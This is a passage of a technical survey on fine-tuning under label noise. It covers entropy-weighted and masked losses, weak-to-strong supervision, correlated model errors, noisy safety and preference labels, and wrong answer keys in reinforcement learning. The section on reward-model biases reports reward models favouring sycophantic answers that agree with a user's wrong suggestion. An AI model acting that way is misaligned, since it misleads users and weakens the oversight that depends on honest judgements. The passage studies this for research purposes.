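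In their pilot experiment, they masked the tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures. This almost eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks, and they concluded that fitting confident conflicts is the main cause of the forgetting.

They then replaced the mask with an entropy weight like the one in the earlier batch example, in a method called entropy-adaptive fine-tuning:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde H_t \,\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde H_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-}20}}{\ln 20}$$

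Here $H_t^{\text{top-}20}$ is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens. It has a correlation of 0.999 with the entropy over the full vocabulary and takes almost no extra memory to compute. The weight is only 0.23 when two tokens are equally likely, so the method also slows learning there.

The table shows results for Qwen and GLM models. The mathematics score averages results on a set of school problems and two years of a competition for American high-school students. The general score averages results on tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronouns.

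| Model and subject | Subject: before | Standard | Entropy weight | General: before | Standard | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
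| Qwen3-4B, use of software tools | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

The models learned the subject about as well as with standard training, and the weighting prevented 35% to 78% of the drop in general scores. The benefit was sometimes narrow. For Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics, most of it came from the test of Chinese pronouns, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5 with standard training and to 83.7 with the weighting. The other two general scores fell by less than two points with either method. Diao and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on these same benchmarks, which may inflate the results for every method in the table.

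The weighting produced these gains by protecting the model's existing abilities from damage by correct training data, not by removing wrong labels. For the mathematics data, a much larger Qwen model answered the problems, and Diao and colleagues kept 19,000 answers that they had verified as correct. A correct answer can still contain a faulty step, but few of the disputed tokens can have been errors.

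Masking can help when the token labels really are wrong. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained small models to find names in text, using labels written by language models. Masking aimed at particular types of error worked better than masking all types alike, and the method raised test scores by 0.8 to 2.0 points on each of four data sets. The language models did not all make the same kinds of mistakes, so a practitioner would have to find out which ones a given model makes.

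### What hard masking costs

Diao and colleagues warn that a hard mask on confident conflicts discards information the model needs to learn the task. In their comparison, the model scored 68.3 on mathematics before fine-tuning, 65.6 after fine-tuning with the mask, and 69.3 after fine-tuning with the entropy weight.

However, this mask differed from the pilot's by dropping the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability. Most of these are probably tokens the model already predicts correctly, such as mathematical symbols, so the experiment does not show how much masking only the conflicts would harm the model's performance. The warning is still plausible, because a model cannot learn a technical term from a masked token.

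In other data there may be almost nothing to mask. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a million Spanish-English sentence pairs, masking tokens in the lowest 25% for both entropy and probability. In an average batch, 2,773 tokens met the entropy condition and 2,619 met the probability condition. If the conditions were independent, about 650 tokens would have met both, but the actual average was 0.36.

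A low-entropy prediction is usually right. When a model is nearly certain of most tokens, the lowest quarter by entropy contains only extremely certain predictions, and the reference text seldom contradicts them. A percentile threshold therefore sets how many tokens meet each condition but not how many the program masks, so it is worth counting the masked tokens before a long training run.

The model forgot as much with so few tokens masked as it did with standard training. Its general score fell from 66.8 to 55.0, compared with 55.8 for the standard loss and 57.8 for the entropy weight. Elastic weight consolidation, a much older method, kept the score at 65.1. It uses general instruction examples to estimate which weights matter for them, and penalises changes to those weights.

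None of these methods protected abilities close to the training task. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 71.1 on following instructions about a translation, such as making it formal or shorter. After fine-tuning, the score fell to about 32 with the standard loss, the mask or the entropy weight, and to 35.3 with elastic weight consolidation. Adding examples of such instructions to the training data kept the score as high as 67.0, but the gain largely disappeared when the training prompts were worded differently from the test prompts.

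### Masking the uncertain tokens instead

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, recommend almost the opposite. They mask the 20% of tokens with the *highest* entropy, along with the 20% where the model's predictions have moved furthest from those of a reference model, here the model before fine-tuning. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

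$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p_{\text{ref},k}}$$

The two groups overlap, so together they make up about 27% of the tokens. On these tokens, two terms that don't depend on the reference token replace the usual loss. One rewards high entropy and the other penalises distance from the reference model.

Their aim is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts at a problem so that some of them succeed. Copying one particular solution word for word can make the attempts too similar. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned on only 3,000 mathematics problems and used another 43,000 for reinforcement learning. They measured accuracy on a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts:

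| Model and stage | One attempt: standard | One attempt: their method | 32 attempts: standard | 32 attempts: their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning | 41.0 | 41.7 | 63.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning | 39.1 | 43.1 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 47.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 48.3 | 51.1 | 72.7 | 78.3 |

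The mask alone had mixed results. Without the two extra terms, the average single-attempt score after fine-tuning was 39.4 for the smaller model, which was worse than standard training, and 41.3 for the larger one, which was better. Adding the extra terms to standard training without a mask did not match the full method either, so the combination seems to matter.

The comparison with random masking is less informative. Dropping a random 10% of tokens and applying the extra terms to them lowered the score on one competition from 46.3 to 35.0. Dropping that many random tokens should do little harm by itself, so the extra terms may have caused most of the decline by making the model less certain of words it should be certain of. The fraction masked also affects the score, which fell from 45.7 to 35.0 on the same competition when Liu and colleagues raised both shares from 20% to 40%.

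### Which tokens have the larger gradients

Both groups justify their choice of which tokens to mask by the size of the gradient. Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts cause very large gradients, while uncertain predictions cause smaller ones. Liu and colleagues argue that uncertain tokens dominate the gradient. Both claims can be checked using the length of $p - e_y$, which is at most about 1.414.

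As in the earlier table, the gradient at the logits has a length of about 0.05 for a token the model expects, close to 1 for an uncertain prediction and close to the limit for a confident conflict. Liu and colleagues compare only the first two cases, and uncertain tokens do have much larger gradients than expected ones. Diao and colleagues are right that a conflict has a larger gradient than an uncertain token, but the difference at the logits is only about 40%, which does not explain why training on conflicts should be destructive and training on uncertain tokens gentle.

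The number of tokens matters more. In the translation data, about one batch in three had a conflict, while every batch had more than 2,600 tokens in the low-probability quarter. Almost all of the pull came from tokens where the model was uncertain. The balance could be different in data with a large cluster of conflicts.

It also matters whether the gradients cancel. Suppose the model's probabilities at some position match how often each token really comes next. Averaged over many answers, the gradient is then zero:

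$$\sum_y p_y\,(p - e_y) = p - p = 0$$

The average squared length of the gradient, however, is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is close to 1 when the model is rightly uncertain and close to 0 when it is rightly certain. Uncertain tokens therefore produce large gradients that cancel over a large data set. Liu and colleagues trained on 3,000 answers, showing the model each one eight times. With so few answers, the gradients cancel less well and the model may memorise the particular words, which is a reason to mask uncertain tokens when data are scarce. Gradients from conflicts point in the same direction whenever the reference answers consistently differ from what the model tends to write, so more data does not make them cancel.

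As before, the limit applies only at the logits, and the effect on the weights may differ. Diao and colleagues wanted to preserve the model's general abilities while training it on 19,000 answers. They regard high-entropy tokens as the points where an argument can go in different directions and the model has most to learn. Liu and colleagues instead wanted to keep several continuations possible for a later stage of training. Both used answers checked for correctness, so neither experiment is evidence about label errors.

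### A gap in knowledge or a conflict

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, distinguish two reasons why a model may give a token a low probability. In a *learnable gap*, the token reflects valid knowledge the model does not have yet. In a *conflict*, the label is noise that contradicts something the model has learned well. The standard loss pushes the model equally hard toward the label in both cases, which helps it fill gaps but does harm when the label is noise.

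They write the size of the gradient at the reference token's logit as a gate multiplied by an error:

$$\underbrace{p_y^{\,\alpha}}_{\text{gate}} \times \underbrace{(1-p_y)}_{\text{error}}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_k p_k^2$$

The exponent $\alpha$ measures how concentrated the whole prediction is. With 20 equally likely tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the gate is 0.86, so the model learns from the reference token almost as usual. If the model gives another token a probability of 0.99 and the reference token 0.001, $\alpha$ is 0.98 and the gate is 0.001, so the reference token is effectively masked.

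On mathematics, this method did better than the standard loss with all four models tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, scored 36.6% with it and 23.5% with the standard loss. Results on medical questions were mixed. Diao and colleagues' entropy weight scored about the same as the standard loss on mathematics, and Wang and colleagues suggest that confident conflicts are rare in a subject the model knows well. Their suggestion fits the translation results better than it fits the large cluster that Diao and colleagues found.

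Wang and colleagues also independently tested for forgetting. After training Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, they gave it ten medical tests. The average score was 43.1 with the standard loss and 44.7 with the entropy weight. The paper prints 41.9 for the entropy weight, but the ten scores it lists average 44.7. Diao and colleagues would predict a gain in this direction, though the gain is small.

The shape of a prediction can distinguish a gap in the model's knowledge from a conflict with it only when the gap leaves the model uncertain. A model that knows only a product's old name will give that name nearly all the probability, so the new name looks like a conflict even though the model should learn it. Diao and colleagues therefore advise against using their method to correct outdated facts, and note that it also preserves a base model's confident mistakes.

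### How well the model already knows the subject

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied when it helps to give improbable tokens less weight. They used the loss $(1-p_y^{\,\alpha})/\alpha$ with a fixed $\alpha$, which Zhang and Sabuncu had proposed for noisy labels. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss becomes $1-p_y$, and its gradient for each token is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the token's probability. They also tried dropping every token with a probability below 0.2.

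To estimate how well a model already knows a subject, they averaged the probabilities it gives to the reference tokens before fine-tuning. They then compared the losses on mathematics, medical questions and puzzles in which the model has to read letters drawn with text characters. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Task and model | Average probability | Before | Standard loss | Loss $1-p_y$ | Threshold of 0.2 |
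|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | – |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | – |

Giving improbable tokens less weight helped a great deal on mathematics, made little difference in medicine and prevented any success on the puzzles. It failed on the puzzles because nearly all their tokens had very low probabilities under the model, and the loss $1-p_y$ scales each token's gradient by its probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the ordinary gradient.

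These tasks differ in many ways, so Li and colleagues also varied the model's size while keeping the task fixed. When the training data were general instructions, the standard loss did better for a 3-billion-parameter model and the loss $1-p_y$ did better for a 14-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, the advantage of $1-p_y$ grew as the model's size increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the model's prior competence matters and that differences between subjects don't fully explain the results.

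A strong model may need only a few of the tokens. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the most probable 10% of tokens, and it did better than with standard training on all of them. The least probable 10% accounted for most of the harm from the standard loss. Tokens that a model already predicts can hardly teach it new mathematics, so this training probably brought out abilities it already had.

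The puzzle results are much less stable than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same kind of puzzle, it solved only 0.8% of them with the standard loss, instead of 35.2%, but 47.7% with the entropy weight. With the loss $1-p_y$, the model solved none in either paper.

The method may not help even when the model is already good at the subject. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced the same weighting by probability under the name DFT and reported gains on mathematics, but warned that it may not suit hard examples or subjects that are rare in the training data. When Diao and colleagues tried DFT, the mathematics score of Qwen3-4B fell to 63.5, compared with 69.4 for standard training, and their other two models also did worse with DFT. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 35.5 with DFT and 41.0 with standard training. In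 both studies, another model had written the training answers, and the researchers had kept only the correct ones. The improbable tokens may have contained what the other model did better, although differences in training could also explain the results.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, look for a compromise. They argue that reducing the weight of improbable tokens suppresses the new behaviour that fine-tuning should teach, while full weight leads the model to overfit particular answers. Their weight for a reference token with probability $q$ is

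$$w = q\left[\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]_+$$

where $\bar p = 0.93$ is roughly the average probability a model gives to tokens in its own answers, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The weight is largest at a probability of about 0.57. It beat both the standard loss and weighting by probability on mathematics with three models.

The methods treat the same token very differently, as four invented cases show. In the last column, only the ratios between values matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale.

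| Reference token | Length of $p - e_y$ | Entropy weight | Gate $p_y^{\,\alpha}$ | Weight by probability | InfoSFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, with probability 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One of two equally likely words | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| One of 20 equally likely words | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Probability 0.001, with 0.99 on another word | 1.41 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

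All four methods remove nearly all of the gradient from tokens where the model confidently predicts a different word. They differ when the token is one of 20 likely words. The entropy weight keeps that token's full gradient, while weighting by probability removes 95% of it. Which method to choose depends mostly on whether the model still has to learn from such tokens.

Li and colleagues recommend computing the average probability of the reference tokens before training, which gives a first indication of whether masking is suitable. If the average is near 0.8, the model probably has enough knowledge of the subject for its disagreements with the labels to be some evidence of errors. If it is near 0.01, masking improbable tokens would remove almost everything the data could teach. The average can mislead when a model is confidently wrong, and it hides variation within the data. For example,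 a set of customer-service answers may consist mostly of ordinary sentences that the model predicts easily, along with a few hundred new prices and product names that it predicts poorly. A mask is most likely to remove those prices and names, so someone who knows the products should read a sample of the disputed tokens before training starts.

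## Learning from human judgements and from weaker models

Someone who knows a product can check its price, but it is harder to check a rater's preference between two answers, a safety rating, a weaker model's answer or the reference answer to a difficult mathematics problem. When a capable model disputes one of these labels, the label may be wrong. But the rater may have had a good reason for it, and several models can make the same mistake.

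### A strong model with a weak supervisor

The critic in the dispute over Yudkowsky's claim about rater errors cited experiments from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could train models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on half of the data with correct labels.
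2. Have the supervisor label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap.

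Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, they recovered only about 10%.

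### A loss that rewards confident disagreement

A student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly also learns the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which trains the student towards its own current answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p, h)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $p$ is the student's prediction, $w$ is the supervisor's prediction, and $h$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Minimizing this loss is the same as training on the mixed label $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha h$, so the gradient at the logits is $p - (1-\alpha)w - \alpha h$.

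Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the supervisor gives it 0.1. Ordinary training pulls the student's probability down towards 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the mixed label gives "yes" a probability of $0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.775$, so training makes the student less confident but leaves its answer as "yes". Masking the example would leave the probability at 0.95.

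Unlike a mask, the extra term affects every example, including those where the student is unsure, so it needs two safeguards. Its weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first 20% of training, and the rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". The second safeguard assumes balanced classes, and the team found that confidence losses worked poorly on highly imbalanced data.

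With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Different methods worked best on the other tasks. In chess, it helped to use a chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next. For preferences, it helped to train the models first on the unlabelled text of the conversations.

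In preliminary trials without careful tuning, simpler methods for handling noisy labels helped little. Training only on the labels in which the supervisor was most confident improved results when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. Zhang and Sabuncu's noise-resistant loss did no better than cross-entropy.

### Whether the student copies the supervisor's errors

After ordinary training, students in many cases agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mostly on examples that the supervisor had got wrong. Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation: the true concept may be simpler for a pretrained model to fit than the supervisor's misunderstandings of it.

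To test how much the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues created labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. In one version, the supervisor could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could predict all of the supervisor's mistakes and did hardly better than it. In another version, the same share of labels was wrong at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the first supervisor's labels, the student removed those errors but kept the predictable ones, returning to roughly that supervisor's accuracy.

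Another experiment made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question. On average, students recovered 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and about 5% with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 20% and 80% without that addition. The confidence loss gives little protection when the supervisor's errors are very easy to predict. This matters for human supervision because models pretrained on human writing may be much better at predicting people's mistakes than those of a small model.

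### What later experiments found

Later work confirms that students can outperform their supervisors, but it does not show that the confidence loss is a general remedy. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) used the loss with a smaller weight of $\alpha = 0.2$ and found only a slight improvement.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 supervisor-student pairs of models on 15 language tasks with the confidence loss. Students gained less on tasks where their mistakes already resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the two models' difference in accuracy.

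They also found that the student was right on 71.9% of the test questions that only the ceiling model got right. It was still right on 42.2% of those that only the supervisor got right, so it had learned things from the supervisor that the ceiling model had not learned from correct labels. A mask based on the student's confident disagreement could remove exactly the labels that it learned these things from.

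A filter can avoid this problem by estimating whether the supervisor was right, instead of asking whether the student agrees. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to do this from the supervisor's internal activations. The network learned from a general set of exam questions with known answers. They then used it to choose training labels for other multiple-choice tests. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the same number of training examples for every method:

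| How they chose the labels | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.1 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 79.4 |
| At random | 69.3 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| Two weak models agree | 70.9 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| Trust network | 73.7 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 |
| Correct labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 87.0 |

The trust network came close to correct labels with all four students. Requiring two weak models to agree helped the OLMo students but was worse than choosing at random for these Qwen students. The trust network needs some correct labels from a similar task, and it worked less well when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

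Learning from a weak model's preference labels remains difficult. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on such labels from one data set and tested them on others. In one case, the confidence loss produced a recovery of 1,537% on the original data, but the student did worse than its supervisor on a second set of harmlessness ratings. A recovery that large means that the ceiling model scored almost the same as the supervisor, so the percentage is not very informative. A method that kept the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model transferred better in most comparisons.

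### Errors that models share

Checking with a second model before masking a label is a safeguard only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

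Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For error rates of 10% and 5%, this gives 0.5% if the errors are independent and 2.5% if their correlation is 0.3. In the second case, the weaker model does not reveal about half of the better model's errors.

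In tests of 15 models on five data sets, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. With one way of reading the models' internal activations, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For a filter, the second model's accuracy matters at least as much as who made it.

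Some errors that two models share can be found without correct labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models label both claims true, they must share an error. If both label the false claim true and the true claim false, they also share an error, but the test misses it because their answers are consistent. Predictable errors are often consistent in this way.

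### Label errors in preference and safety data

Checking safety labels by hand is expensive. Ten judgements for each label in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments with seven labels each, would have cost roughly two million dollars. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, therefore used an algorithm to look for errors in 11 safety data sets:

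| Data | Labels flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments, seven labels such as "toxic" and "threat" | 2.2% to 5.7% |
| PKU SafeRLHF | 4.5% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 7.0% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% |

The average was 6.16%. Some of the errors are obvious. In one conversation labelled unsafe, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books, and the assistant replies that there is no legal way to do it.

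However, people did not check all the flagged labels, so these are estimates of the noise rate. The algorithm assumes that texts with similar representations have the same true label. This could produce false flags when two nearly identical conversations differ in the one sentence that makes the answer dangerous. The algorithm also misses mistakes that similar texts share, as does a mask that leaves out disputed examples. Correcting the flagged labels did improve classifiers trained on the data.

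Preference labels are harder to check because often neither answer is objectively better. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) notes that preference data have no ground truth, so its benchmark compares cleaning methods by how well models perform after training on the cleaned data.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, studied Anthropic's HH data, in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. They had eight reward models, which score answers according to how much people are likely to prefer them, vote on every pair:

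| Models agreeing with the human choice | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

They then had three annotators review 40 pairs from each row and explain their choices. Where no model had agreed with the original label and most of the annotators also rejected it, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes. In one, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred an answer suggesting that the user ask the dog. Another 18% came from differences in taste or standards, and in the other 18% both answers were bad. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, only 2% of the cases were mistakes, and 94% came from differences in taste or standards.

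Based on these findings, the cleaning method reverses a label when all eight models dispute it, keeps most of the contested pairs, and removes the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agree with the label, because both answers in those pairs are often bad. This reverses about 7% of the labels and removes about 8% of the pairs.

A Llama model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data in 77% of 100 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it may favor the same answers as the reward models, so this is weaker evidence that people would prefer the cleaned-data model's answers. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the data, and cleaned labels may be easier to predict.

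### When the disagreement is about values

Some safety labels depend mostly on facts, such as whether a recipe would produce a poison, and others depend on what the rater values. One person may want an assistant to refuse a risky question, while another wants it to give careful advice. Zhu and colleagues mention annotators who call a comment harmful only if it contains openly offensive words, and others who include milder trolling. An annotator can apply either standard without error, so the labels have no noise rate until someone decides which standard the task uses.

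A mask treats these differences as mistakes by the minority. A reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 95% of raters prefer a short answer and 5% a detailed one, the reward model's scores for the two answers should differ by $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. The looser thresholds from the earlier 950/50 example would mask the minority's labels, and training on the rest would keep widening the difference. When the difference reaches 6, the reward model predicts that only 0.25% of people prefer the detailed answer.

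This carries over to the assistant. Assistants are often trained to maximise the score $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. If both answers were originally equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the assistant gives the detailed answer 5% of the time without the mask and 0.25% of the time with it. A smaller $\beta$ suppresses the minority's answer even without a mask.

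The loss is more serious when the minority knows something the other raters don't, such as that a phrase is a slur. As with the boars labelled "pig", the mask would then remove the only correct labels.

It therefore helps to record which rater gave each label and to check whether disputed labels come from particular groups. Showing raters the same pair again, as suggested earlier for finding slips, also identifies settled views, which should stay in the data. Training on the share of raters who chose each answer preserves their disagreement. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option so raters don't have to make an arbitrary choice.

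### Biases that agreement cannot expose

Reward models can all agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, changing one feature at a time.

To test for sycophancy, they took questions that each of five models could otherwise judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. All five would fail together about 1% of the time if their errors were independent, and 24% of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible. These limits are rough because each model had its own set of questions, but they show that we can conclude little from the number of models without knowing how their errors overlap.

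All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. If a rater rightly chose a hedged correct answer, the models might all dispute that choice. A program that reverses unanimously disputed labels would then reward overconfidence.

Length bias varied more between models. An older model preferred long answers, as expected, but several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had overcorrected. To measure this, the team compared a wrong answer with each of two correct ones, one of about 170 words and a wordier one of about 480. A model without length bias should choose the short and long correct answers equally often over the wrong one.

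Before filtering, a practitioner can run the same kind of test by changing the length, tone or user's opinion in a few hundred pairs, without changing which answer is correct, and checking whether the reference model's preference changes. Fein and colleagues reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position by removing a matching direction from the model's internal activations. This did not work for sycophancy, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

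### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Models can learn mathematics by trying each problem several times. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every $A_i$ is set to zero.

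Suppose the correct answer is 14 but the key has 12. If all 16 attempts arrive at 14, they all get a reward of 0, and the problem does not change the model. If one attempt mistakenly arrives at 12, its $A_i$ is 3.9, while each of the 15 correct attempts gets −0.26. The total push towards the wrong answer is largest when half of the attempts match the key.

Programmers can look for wrong answer keys by applying the masking rule to final answers, for example by dropping a problem when at least 14 of 16 attempts give the same answer and none matches the key. With GRPO, this mainly saves computing time, because a problem with no matches has no effect anyway. The filter does not catch the more harmful wrong keys, which are those the model sometimes matches.

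The filter helps more when a method compares each reward with an average over many problems. If that average is 0.5, each correct answer of 14 gets −0.5, so training makes that answer less likely.

#### The risk to hard problems

Models also reach the same wrong answer repeatedly when a problem contains a trap, such as a special case that the obvious method misses. The filter cannot tell this from a wrong key. Here is an invented set of 1,000 problems, in which 3% of keys are wrong:

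| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong keys, all flagged | 27 | 3 |
| Correct keys on which the model consistently disagrees | 9 (1%) | 19 (20%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 14% |

The filter works well on the easy problems but removes a fifth of the hard problems whose keys are correct, even though the noise rate is the same.

Permanently dropping a hard problem also prevents the model from learning it later. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 16 attempts have a 72% chance of all failing, and the filter may then drop the problem. If training instead made ten rounds of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 96%, even if the model did not improve in the meantime.

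Training on easy problems doesn't fully replace training on hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, average performance improved, but the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training.

#### Training on a weak model's answers

Direct evidence about filters for wrong keys is scarce. In the closest experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a weak model's answers as keys for competition problems. They trained Qwen3 students with GRPO and tested them on a competition for American high-school students, on which the weak model scored 4.3%:

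| Keys | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.9 | 18.9 |
| Weak model's answers, chosen without a filter | 19.6 | 26.0 |
| Weak model's answers, chosen by the trust network | 22.0 | 26.6 |
| Correct answers | 22.9 | 27.4 |

Only 69% of the answers the trust network selected were correct, but the students still gained about 90% as much as they did from correct keys. Without the filter, they gained over 70% as much. This fits the expectation that many wrong keys have little effect because students rarely match them. But there was no comparison with random rewards, so part of the gain may have come from practice with the format of the problems.

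The trust network also tended to favour easier problems. That did little harm here, but every method used the same number of problems, so the experiment does not show what the discarded hard ones could have added.

#### Which reward errors do harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how wrong rewards affect training. In its simplified model, an answer's influence on its own score is proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. An answer that the model almost never gives therefore has little influence, even if its reward is badly wrong. Giving a poor answer too low a reward is also usually harmless if the reward is below the model's initial average.

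The harmful errors are rewards that are too high for bad answers the model is likely to give. They can lead the model to adopt those answers or slow its progress towards better ones. An error can even help if it gives a low reward to a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one, because with the true reward, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. For the same reason, partial credit can hinder training when a model produces partly correct solutions much more often than complete ones.

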